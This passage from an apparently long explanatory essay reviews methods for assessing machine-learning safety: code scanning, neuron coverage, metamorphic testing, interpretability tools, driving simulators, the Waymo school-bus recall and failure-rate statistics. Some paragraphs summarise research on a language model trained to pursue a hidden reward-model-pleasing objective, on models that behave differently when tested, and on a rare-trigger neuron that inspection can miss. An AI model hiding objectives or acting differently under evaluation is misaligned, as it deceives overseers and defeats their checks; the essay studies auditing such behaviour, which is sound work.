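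Some models also come with their own Python code, which runs when the model loads. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. Bandit, a security linter, reported at least one problem in 7.7 per cent of these. But 78 per cent of its findings were uses of Python's `assert` statement, which are usually harmless, and the most frequent serious finding made up 0.06 per cent. An assessor who passed on the full list would repeat the mistake made with the Washington metro alarms. Siddiq and colleagues reduced the work by first identifying the files that can run while a model loads, which were 67,009 of 128,487 across five sharing sites.

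The rest of the borrowed code is in software libraries. An assessor can list each library with its exact version and compare the list with public records of known vulnerabilities. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it finds only vulnerabilities that somebody has already reported.

### Reading a clean result

Besides the source code and the model file, an assessor needs the library versions and the compiler settings. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, can confirm that the deployed file is the one the assessor examined. An assessor who can only query the system can repeat a fixed set of queries, which may reveal that something has changed. Computing time is rarely the obstacle, since Yang and colleagues' tool needs about three seconds per notebook. It is harder to find someone who knows the system well enough to decide which warnings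 matter.

If a sound analyser reports no errors, no run of the code can contain the type of error it checks for, provided its assumptions about the inputs and compiler hold. A clean result from a linter, leakage detector or file scanner is weaker evidence, because it means only that the tool found none of the patterns it looks for.

None of these results covers what the network has learned, and Hains and colleagues conclude that methods which follow a program's branches cannot verify a neural network. (An analyser can carry ranges through the weights, but that is a proof about the network and is much harder to compute.) If someone replaced all the weights in an ACAS Xu network with random numbers of ordinary size, its advice to the aircraft would be worthless, but every check on the code would give the same result. The code would still be free of division by zero, running one encounter would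 still execute every statement, and the file would be as safe to open as before.

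## Testing and inspecting the learned part as if it were software

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because a single test runs almost all of its code. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of car safety engineering which found that about 40 per cent of software safety methods do not apply to machine-learning models. Researchers have tried to adapt some of these methods by applying them to the numbers inside the network.

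### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the best-known coverage measure for neural networks, in *DeepXplore* (2017). It treats each unit of the network, or neuron, roughly as older measures treat a statement in a program. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, and neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons that are covered.

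The small network introduced earlier, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), has two neurons before its output. It must satisfy y ≥ 0.001.

| Input (x1, x2) | First neuron | Second neuron | y | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | met |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | met |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | violated |

Together, the first two inputs activate both neurons, so coverage is 100 per cent, and both tests pass. But y is the distance between x1 and x2, so the requirement fails whenever they are less than 0.001 apart. The third input is one of these failures, but it activates neither neuron, so a tester who kept only the tests that raised coverage would discard it.

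A finer measure, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's range into k sections and requires a test that lands in each. With ten sections, eighteen tests can cover every section of both neurons if the difference between the inputs is set to 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, once in each direction. But y never falls below 0.15 in these tests, so they again miss the fault despite full coverage.

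Counting combinations of neurons would work better. A tester who had to find an input with both neurons at zero would find the fault at once, because that happens only when x1 = x2. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, so the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these patterns may be impossible, but nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

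Coverage figures are also hard to interpret unless the tester gives the threshold. In *DeepXplore*, a set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered between 57.7 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons. The networks and settings differ, but the settings alone can make a large difference. In a later study of eight networks, suites of 100 images covered 86 per cent of neurons on average with the threshold at 0, and 1.2 per cent with it at 0.75.

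### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

That study, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), used six networks that classified images and two that steered a car. The researchers altered the images with two standard attacks, which search for small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They added a term to the attacks that favored changes that spread activity across more neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with different levels of coverage.

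If coverage is a good guide to finding faults, test suites with higher coverage should cause the networks to make mistakes more often. Of 64 correlations, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Suites with higher coverage also tended to have less natural images, and they often pushed the networks' answers towards a few categories.

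Part of this result may come from the method. The reward for activating neurons competes with the attack's main goal, and the average success rate fell from 65 per cent with no reward to 35 per cent at the strongest setting. So the experiment is better evidence against creating tests by maximising coverage than against measuring the coverage of tests chosen in another way. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise warn against coverage as a goal for generating tests, but don't call coverage useless.

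Earlier studies had reported that high-coverage tests exposed more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the tests probably found faults because the testers were searching for adversarial inputs, and that the coverage was incidental. An experiment by Yan and colleagues, summarised in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), is consistent with this explanation. They retrained networks on tests from a coverage-driven tool. Coverage rose but the networks' quality did not, and an ordinary attack that did not target coverage worked better than the tool.

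Defenders of coverage replied that the problem was how crudely it was counted. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, took into account how much different parts of a network matter to its behaviour. Yuan and colleagues went further in 2023 with a measure called NLC. Instead of using a threshold, it records how widely the outputs in each layer spread and how they vary together. In their experiments, NLC beat the older measures.

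*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found serious problems with NLC. Adding tests can lower the score, even though the larger suite still includes everything the smaller one did. For example, if a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance of its output is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell from the score when to stop.

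Kim and colleagues also objected to how Yuan and colleagues had judged the measures. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than images with small alterations that left the network's answers unchanged, because they considered the altered images a weak test. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of image on 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty versions, and the altered images exposed 46. That difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that they are clearly worse.

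### Coverage of language models

The newest evidence for language models comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026). *Antidote or Placebo?* tried seven coverage measures on models including BERT, T5 and a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, leaving out measures that would take too long to compute on a large model.

The main experiment started with 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly, then added either altered inputs that it misclassified or altered inputs that it still classified correctly. For example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the model's answer, while misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not. If coverage is sensitive to faults, it should rise more when the misclassified inputs are added. On average, it rose by only about 0.3 percentage points more. With one measure, on LLaMA-type models, the correctly classified inputs raised coverage by 21.6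 points and the misclassified ones raised it by 22.1. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new inputs, whether or not they revealed an error. At the lowest threshold, BERT's coverage could not rise because the original inputs had already covered every neuron.

Coverage did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues found that it ranked test suites in the expected order, from many different inputs down to many near-copies of a few, in 44 of 56 comparisons. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a similar result for some measures, including plain neuron coverage, which rise only slightly when a tester adds rephrased versions of questions already in the suite. The expected order is open to dispute, though, because Kim and colleagues showed that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images can keep most of the variety of a full test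 set, at least as the network represents it.

Coverage also helped Ren and colleagues to generate tests. They made 10,000 altered inputs at random, and 1,589 of them caused errors. When they used three measures together to choose which inputs to alter further, the number rose to 2,045. This is a useful gain, but plain neuron coverage alone produced only 1,604. Using the measures also took more computing time, especially for tasks where the model writes text. All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the figures may not apply to the systems that people now deploy.

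Some recent proposals for language models replace neuron counts with other measures of coverage. *RACC* (2026) measures coverage over directions in the model's internal representations, which combine the activity of many neurons. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how many of the requirements written in a prompt a test suite checks. A test covers a requirement if emphasising that requirement raises the probability that a language model assigns to the test. This second measure is closer to aviation practice, where engineers derive tests from written requirements, but it depends on a language model's interpretation of the requirement, which may be wrong.

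Low coverage at a stated threshold gives an assessor good reason to look for situations the tests left out, but high coverage is not evidence that a network is safe.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

Coverage, at best, helps a tester choose inputs. The tester still has to decide whether each output is right, and a learned component often has no written answer to compare it with. Someone can label a photograph "cyclist", but a photograph of a bend in the road may have no single correct steering angle.

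Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking a relation between two outputs. A tester can say that the steering angle for the bend should stay about the same in rain without knowing the exact angle. DeepRoad, a tool that Harel-Canada and colleagues describe, uses a generative network to add rain or snow to road photographs. If the steering network turns 3 degrees left on the dry road and 12 degrees right on the altered version, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

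The relation is a specification and may be wrong. A careful driver might take the bend differently in snow, so the tester has to decide how much change to allow. The repainted photograph may not resemble anything a real camera would record, so a failure on it may not matter. A network can also satisfy the relation while failing its real requirement. For example, swapping x1 and x2 in the small network never changes y, so a test of that symmetry passes on every input, including those where y is zero.

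Differential testing compares separate systems that ought to agree. *DeepXplore* gives the same image to several networks trained for the same task, then alters the image until at least one of them gives a different answer from the others. If darkening a photograph slightly makes one detector miss a cyclist that two others still find, a person can look at the picture and check whether the cyclist is there. The ACAS Xu networks can be compared with the large table they were meant to reproduce, and any disagreement would be an error in the compression. Anthropic's engineers used differential testing when they compared Claude's results on different processors.

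This approach cannot find errors that all the systems share. Three detectors trained on the same photographs may all miss the cyclist with the ladder. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure and have long worried about it in backup systems. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018 and found none that focused on defending against such failures. A second network trained on different data would be a better check than a copy of the first, but the two may still have learned the same misleading pattern.

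Metamorphic and differential testing are easier to apply than neuron coverage because their basic comparisons need only query access. *DeepXplore* needs more access because it searches for both disagreement and high neuron coverage. Like any counterexample, a failure that either method finds is a specific case that someone can examine, but it does not give a failure rate.

### Reading the network's internals

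An engineer can sometimes find a fault in ordinary code by reading it, and the same is true of the small network. Anyone who reads its formula carefully can see that y is the distance between the inputs and so must be zero when they are equal, which is the fault that 100 per cent coverage missed. A large network has too many weights for a person to read, so researchers have developed tools that search its internals for something people can understand.

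Some of these tools show which parts of an input affect the output. Mohseni and colleagues describe one that researchers applied to a network trained to steer a car. It showed that the network had learned to respond to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. This is reassuring, since the network might have learned to follow something irrelevant, such as the shadows of trees. But it is evidence only about the pictures the researchers examined.

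A probe is a narrower test of whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the cyclist detector distinguishes night from day. She runs it on a thousand photographs, records the outputs of one layer, and labels each photograph "night" or "day". She then trains a very simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, to predict the label. If the classifier also works on new photographs, the layer contains the information.

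A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In the small network, a probe could identify the larger input perfectly, because the first neuron is above zero exactly when x1 is greater than x2. But y is the same whichever input is larger, so this information doesn't affect the answer. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as predicted.

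A probe can find only what the assessor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to produce a list of candidates without that limit. It is a second network, trained on the recorded activity of the first. For each input, it has to rebuild the activity as a sum of fixed patterns:

activity ≈ z1 × pattern 1 + z2 × pattern 2 + …

There may be many thousands of patterns, but training forces nearly all the z values to be zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each pattern, called a feature, will then correspond to one recognisable thing. Single neurons often don't, because they may respond to several unrelated subjects. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts or pictures that activate it most strongly.

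These names are guesses. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two ways to test them. If a feature is named "legal threats", a researcher can write new texts with and without legal threats and check whether the feature responds only to the texts that contain them. She can also turn the feature up or down and see whether legal threats appear in the model's writing or disappear from it. The second test matters more for safety, because a feature can respond reliably to a subject without affecting what the model does.

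Researchers have recently begun to examine the autoencoders themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with ones in which some essential part, such as the list of patterns, consists of random numbers that training cannot change. It scores both on four common measures: how well they rebuild the activity, how easily people can interpret their features, and how useful those features are for probes and for changing the model's behaviour. Assessors should ask for this comparison. Fully trained autoencoders ought to score much higher, and if they don't, a good score on these measures is not evidence that an autoencoder has found anything real in the model.

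The measuring software can also be wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests its software in 37 ways. Some tests have answers that a person can work out on paper. For example, a feature that never responds must score exactly zero. Others train a toy network whose internal structure the researchers already know, and check that the audit recovers it. These tests are a sensible minimum for any inspection tool, but passing them on a toy network doesn't show that the tool works on a large language model.

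A harder test is to hide a fault in a realistic model and see whether people can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give answers that reward models (the programs that rate answers during training) would score highly, even where those ratings were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three found the objective using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and specially designed questions. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

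This is good evidence that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, and it suggests that access matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence that inspecting internals works, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and we don't know how they would have done with the weights alone. There were also only four teams, and an objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

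### When an inspection finds nothing

Inspectors can refute a claim that a system is safe by finding a dangerous mechanism and confirming that changing it changes the system's behaviour, but finding nothing is much less informative. Inspection could be especially valuable for language models that detect when someone is testing them, because their behaviour in tests is a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

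Suppose the small network had a third neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.999), whose output was multiplied by 1,000 and added to y. The neuron would do nothing unless x1 and x2 were both very close to 1. At (1, 1) it would raise y from 0 to 1. Only about one in two million input pairs drawn evenly from the permitted range would activate it. A researcher who recorded the network's activity on 10,000 such pairs would have a 99.5 per cent chance of recording only zeros from this neuron. A probe trained on those zeros could not use the neuron, and nothing in them would lead an autoencoder to include a feature for it.

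In a three-neuron network, an inspector could still find the mechanism by reading the weights. In a large network, the inspector depends on recorded activity and on tools that leave some of it unexplained. The inspector may miss a mechanism because it responds only to inputs that nobody recorded, because it is spread across many features that each look harmless, or because it lies in the part of the activity that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The inspector may also have found the right feature but mislabelled it. Mohseni and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had proved interpretability methods complete, and that designers used them mainly to improve networks rather than to support safety assessments. A negative result is therefore closer to a clean report from a linter than to one from a sound analyser. The assessor should state which layers the inspectors examined, which inputs they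 recorded, and how much of the activity their tools could account for.

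## Building a simulator and checking it against the world

A simulator can follow what happens after a network gives its answer, which code review and inspection of the network's internals leave out. For example, if the braking system reacts half a second late, the car is closer to the cyclist in the next image, and the detector has to handle that image too. The reliability of the result depends on how well the simulator's builders represented the car, the cyclist and the street.

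### The parts of a simulator

A driving simulator works in small time steps. In each step it calculates what the car's sensors would detect, sends this to the driving software, receives steering and braking commands, and works out where the car and other road users will be a moment later. This repeats, perhaps 25 times a second, until the test ends, for example when the car has passed a cyclist or hit her.

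The dynamics model determines how the simulated vehicle moves. For ACAS Xu it can be very simple, with aircraft that fly at constant speed and turn at a fixed rate. For a car on a wet bend, it has to include the tyres, the suspension and the delay between the command to brake and the braking, and engineers have to measure all of these. They can avoid some of this work by using real hardware. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) mentions tests in which a real vehicle interacts with virtual traffic. The braking is then real, but each test takes as long as a real drive and costs much more than a run on a computer.

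The simulator may also have to imitate the sensors. It can test the braking rule alone by supplying the cyclist's exact position, without drawing anything, but testing the detector requires pictures. A graphics engine can draw them from hand-built models, which lets the tester move the cyclist or change the weather at will, but the pictures look artificial, and *SimScale* (2025) attributes a significant gap between simulation and reality to simulators of this kind. Software can instead reconstruct a street in three dimensions from a recorded drive and show it from new positions. This looks much more like the real street, but it only works for streets that someone has already filmed.

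Other road users can come from recordings too. *OccSim* (2026) describes a simulator, Nocturne, that replays journeys from a data set published by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. Replayed road users behave realistically, but they cannot react to the simulated car. If it stops where the recorded car drove on, the van behind will drive through it. Simulated traffic that follows rules, such as keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, does react, but it is more orderly than most real traffic. Developers can also train a model on recorded traffic to generate road users that react and are less orderly, but that model is another learned component they have to check.

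A scenario generator sets how each run begins. Engineers can write scenarios by hand, which suits hazards they already know about, or copy them from recordings, which contain few emergencies. They can also use an algorithm to search for dangerous scenarios. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did this with PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. Five numbers defined each scenario: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. The algorithm kept a population of ten scenarios, and for 150 minutes it combined and altered the most dangerous ones.

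Finally, the simulator needs a pass criterion. Car manufacturers had asked that PeVi detect pedestrians who were "close to the car" when there was "a risk of collision", and the engineers had to quantify those phrases. Borg and colleagues called a scenario critical if the car came within one metre of the pedestrian or within half a second of hitting her, and a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect her. In one simulator, 396 of 400 scenarios ended in a collision, but only 229 counted as violations. The criterion is defensible because PeVi only gives a warning and never brakes, but it would be misleading to report that the other 171 scenarios "passed", since at least 167 of them ended in a collision.

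### Comparing simulated and recorded runs

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* defines fidelity as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real thing. A simulator can be accurate about braking distances but very inaccurate about glare, so safety engineers assess it for a particular use rather than for realism in general. In the established procedure, called verification, validation and accreditation, they declare what they will use the simulator for and show that it is accurate enough for that use (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026, *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*).

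The basic check is to drive a real car through a manoeuvre, record it, run the same manoeuvre in the simulator and compare the two. The recordings also show how much the real car varies from run to run, and the simulator has to include that variation.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when it detects a cyclist standing 38 metres ahead. In the simulator, the brakes respond after 0.3 seconds and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car covers 6 metres before it starts braking and 20² / (2 × 7), or about 28.6 metres, while it brakes. It stops after 34.6 metres, more than 3 metres short of the cyclist.

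But suppose recordings from a test track show delays between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds and decelerations between 6 and 8 metres per second squared. With the best values the car stops after 29 metres, and with the worst it needs 43.3 metres and hits the cyclist. Carrying the measured ranges through to the result is called propagating uncertainty. Here it changes the result from a comfortable pass to a finding that the car will probably stop in time, but not always. The two worst values may seldom occur together, so a fuller analysis would draw both from their measured distributions and count how often the car fails to stop in time.

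Some simulators also give different results when the same scenario runs twice. This flakiness is separate from the reality gap but makes it harder to measure. The remedy is to repeat runs. Borg and colleagues ran every scenario 20 times in one of their two simulators and used the most frequent result, because about one in five messages between that simulator and PeVi was lost.

Comparing a simulator with real-world recordings supports claims only about conditions like those in the recordings. If every recorded stop was on dry asphalt, the comparison provides no evidence that a simulated stop on ice is accurate. Developers can stay within this limit only if they have written down the intended operating conditions. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that experts at a 2024 seminar considered the industry's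 poor and inconsistent specification of those conditions a critical problem.

### The same tests in two simulators

Borg and colleagues ran their search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and then replayed each simulator's scenarios in the other. They tried hard to make the two match. Moving PeVi and the search algorithm from one simulator to the other took a two-month research visit, and they kept the scene as simple as they could, with one car and one pedestrian on a straight road and no buildings or pedestrian shadows.

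Of the 229 violations that the search found in PreScan, only 78 (34 per cent) were also violations in Pro-SiVIC. In 45 of the others, PeVi detected the pedestrian, and in 106 the car no longer came dangerously close to her. Another 38 scenarios changed from safe to unsafe, so the two simulators disagreed on 189 of the 400 scenarios. The results agreed much more closely when Pro-SiVIC's scenarios were replayed in PreScan, where 212 of 236 violations (90 per cent) recurred and every safe scenario stayed safe.

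The failures also followed different patterns in the two simulators. In PreScan, most violations involved a car going faster than 68 kilometres per hour. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed better separated violations from safe runs. PeVi did badly at high speed in both simulators, with a violation in every scenario above 72 kilometres per hour. An engineer with only one simulator could not have told this solid finding from the doubtful ones. But the study included no physical car, so it cannot show which simulator was more accurate where they disagreed, or whether both were wrong where they agreed.

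These results are relevant to Kroll and Berzins's objection about periscope sightings, that simulated rare events may not follow the real pattern. The usual reply is that a search for failures doesn't need the real frequencies, because one counterexample disproves a claim about every input. Borg and colleagues' algorithm did not account for how often pedestrians really step out at a given angle, but it still found hundreds of violations.

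This is right about frequencies, but it assumes that the simulated physics and sensors are accurate, and two-thirds of PreScan's violations disappeared in another simulator. Someone should therefore check a simulated failure on a test track, or at least in a second simulator. The objection also still fully applies to anyone who wants to know how often the system will fail.

### A simulator against a physical car

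In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a physical car, one-sixteenth of normal size, that drove itself around an 11-metre indoor track. They rebuilt the track in a simulator from a photograph and matched the virtual camera to the real one. Three types of network steered the car, and all could complete 50 laps without leaving the road, both in the simulator and on the real track.

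The steering commands for the simulated and real cars were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths differed. The real car followed a more jagged line, perhaps because its images were noisier and its motors took time to respond. An assessor who ran only an open-loop test, which compares just the commands, would have concluded that the simulator was faithful.

Stocco and colleagues then altered the camera images. On some laps they added ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog or poor contrast, and on others they added an adversarial pattern designed to push the steering to one side. They scored each lap from 0 (no failure) to 15 (the car left the track for good in the first stretch) and compared the scores.

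| Interference | Configurations | Same severity | Worse on the real car | Worse in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corruptions | 285 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 56% | 0% | 44% |

So the simulator underestimated the effect of blur and bad light and overestimated the effect of deliberate attacks, and no single safety margin could correct for both. Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can test adversarial attacks in simulation alone, but the attacks in their study altered the image digitally after the camera had taken it. A pattern painted on a road might have a different effect.

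The most useful figure for an assessor is how many simulated passes were wrong. Stocco and colleagues examined 86 configurations that had passed in simulation, and 25 of them (29 per cent) failed on the real track. They also found a way to choose which passes to recheck, by running each network on the same image many times with random parts switched off and measuring how widely its answers spread. Rechecking only the 42 configurations with the widest spread would have caught 21 of the 25 failures. In all four failures it missed, the car left the track and did not return.

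These numbers are hard to interpret because the networks in the simulator had trained on simulated images, while the networks on the real car had trained on real ones. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the networks, and a developer who tests the same trained network in both settings might see more or less disagreement.

Later work has looked for the sources of the gap. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation, two setups that mix real and virtual elements, and fully real driving, again with a small car on simple tracks. It separates a perception gap, in what the car sees, from an actuation gap, in how it moves. Tests that include the real vehicle help with the actuation gap. More realistic pictures help with the perception gap but not the actuation gap, and they can contain objects that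 aren't in the real scene. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds recorded city drives inside a standard simulator, CARLA. In a single urban scenario, its more lifelike pictures brought a driving model's behaviour closer to the real runs.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) runs lane-keeping software in two simulators and gives priority to failures that occur in both. This predicted failures on a digital twin (a close virtual copy of a particular car) better than either simulator did alone. But the twin is also a simulation, so the result doesn't show that combining the simulators would predict a physical car's failures.

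### Simulators learned from video

A world model is a network that has learned from recordings how a scene changes. Given a few frames of video and a steering command, it generates the frames that might follow. Developers can connect driving software to the model and run closed-loop tests without building virtual streets or writing physics code.

Engineers usually test an untrusted network in a simulator that they have checked against physics. Oefinger and colleagues argue that using a world model as the simulator reverses this relationship of trust, because the world model is itself an unchecked network. Comparing its output with recordings is of limited help because the model generates futures that never happened.

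Another problem is that most of the recordings come from people driving normally, so the model has learned what happens after the actions people usually take. The software under test may do something else, such as braking very late behind a cyclist. If the recordings contain almost no late braking, the model has little basis for predicting what follows, and it might well show the cyclist riding on unharmed, as cyclists nearly always do in the recordings. Its predictions are therefore least reliable when the driving software is most dangerous. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) similarly finds that such models often perform well in situations like those in training but degrade sharply in others.

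Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, in which each level requires the ones below it:

| Level | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks plausible and stays stable |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within a declared range and length of run, and the model refuses inputs outside it |
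| L3 | Developers can tell the world model's failures from those of the software under test |
| L4 | Results in the simulator predict real results within the declared range |

A verdict counts as evidence of safety only at L4. When the team tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona, the one with the better-looking video was worse at following actions. This shows that good video does not guarantee correct reactions, though two models are too few to establish a general pattern. The scheme is still a proposal. Nobody has shown that the levels are sufficient or in the right order, and there are no general methods yet for declaring the range at L2.

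World models may still be useful. Oefinger and colleagues cite WorldGym, in which the ranking of robot-control programs in a learned simulator correlated with their real performance. Such a ranking may help a developer choose the better of two programs, but an assessor needs more evidence to decide whether either is safe, because the better program may still be dangerous.

### Waymo and the school buses

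A failure can persist despite a company's checks. Waymo uses simulation, and Stocco and colleagues mention a technique it developed for generating realistic sensor data. Its cars still repeatedly passed stopped school buses, both before and after a fix.

Waymo gave its account of the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The driving software had long included a feature that kept the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

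The old feature had not caused this problem before, and better prediction seemed like an improvement. The fault appeared only when the two worked together as the car yielded to a school bus. A simulation could have caught it only if it included a bus that remained stationary with its lights on and required the car to stop and stay stopped. Every run would have passed a "no collision" criterion, since Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour.

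Waymo noticed the problem through on-road monitoring and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, "following successful validation". The filing gives no details of that validation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded a description of every related test and simulation, including the measures used and the findings.

In early December, the Austin school district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses of different makes. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours, and that two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest violations to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all after the last car got the fix.

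The January incident had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A simulator in which the assistant always answers correctly would never produce this failure. The assistant is part of the system, so the simulation should include the assistant's wrong answers.

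The public documents do not show which school-bus scenarios Waymo simulated, if any, so we cannot conclude from them that simulation failed. They do show that Waymo's validation, whatever it involved, did not stop the violations. The later software may have done better. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. In November 2026 the regulator nevertheless opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it.

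Austin police had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars by mid-January, compared with more than 7,000 by all vehicles. These counts don't show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers, because Waymo's cars may have encountered far fewer stopped school buses. In its letter, the regulator also asked how many times each car had encountered one, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

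## Estimating failure rates from simulated runs

A simulator can count every situation a system faces, which is often impossible on public roads. But a system safe enough to approve fails so rarely that most tests end without a failure.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent of each other. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

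(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, an assessor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Claiming a rate below one in ten million with the same confidence takes about 30 million clean runs.

"95 per cent confidence" means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, n runs without a failure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/n. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the claim of one in ten million would then need about 47 million runs.

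Thirty million runs may be practical with enough computers. If each run lasts 30 seconds and the simulator works at real-time speed, one computer would need 28 years and a thousand computers about ten days. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the developer changes the system. The runs must also be independent draws from the situations that the claim covers. A thousand versions of one encounter, each with the other aircraft moved by a metre, provide little more evidence than a single run.

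Real driving is much slower. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about their RAND Corporation report, gives the best-known figure, which is that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This follows from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Fleets have grown since 2016, but the required distance is the same. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

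The calculation treats the clean miles as the only evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list calls this unrealistic, because any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it drives. The contributor and colleagues ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system fails only once in ten million runs, but sees a 10 per cent chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 10,000. If the flaw existed, the chance of 30,000 clean runs in a row would be only 5 per cent. After 30,000 clean runs, the assessor can therefore lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

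This takes 30,000 runs instead of 30 million, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assessor's initial 90 per cent confidence. The runs barely test that confidence, because a system that failed once in a million runs would probably pass them too. The simple 3/n calculation remains a useful check on exaggerated claims. The same contributor still sees people claim very high levels of safety on evidence that would be far too little even under the most favourable assumptions.

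### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

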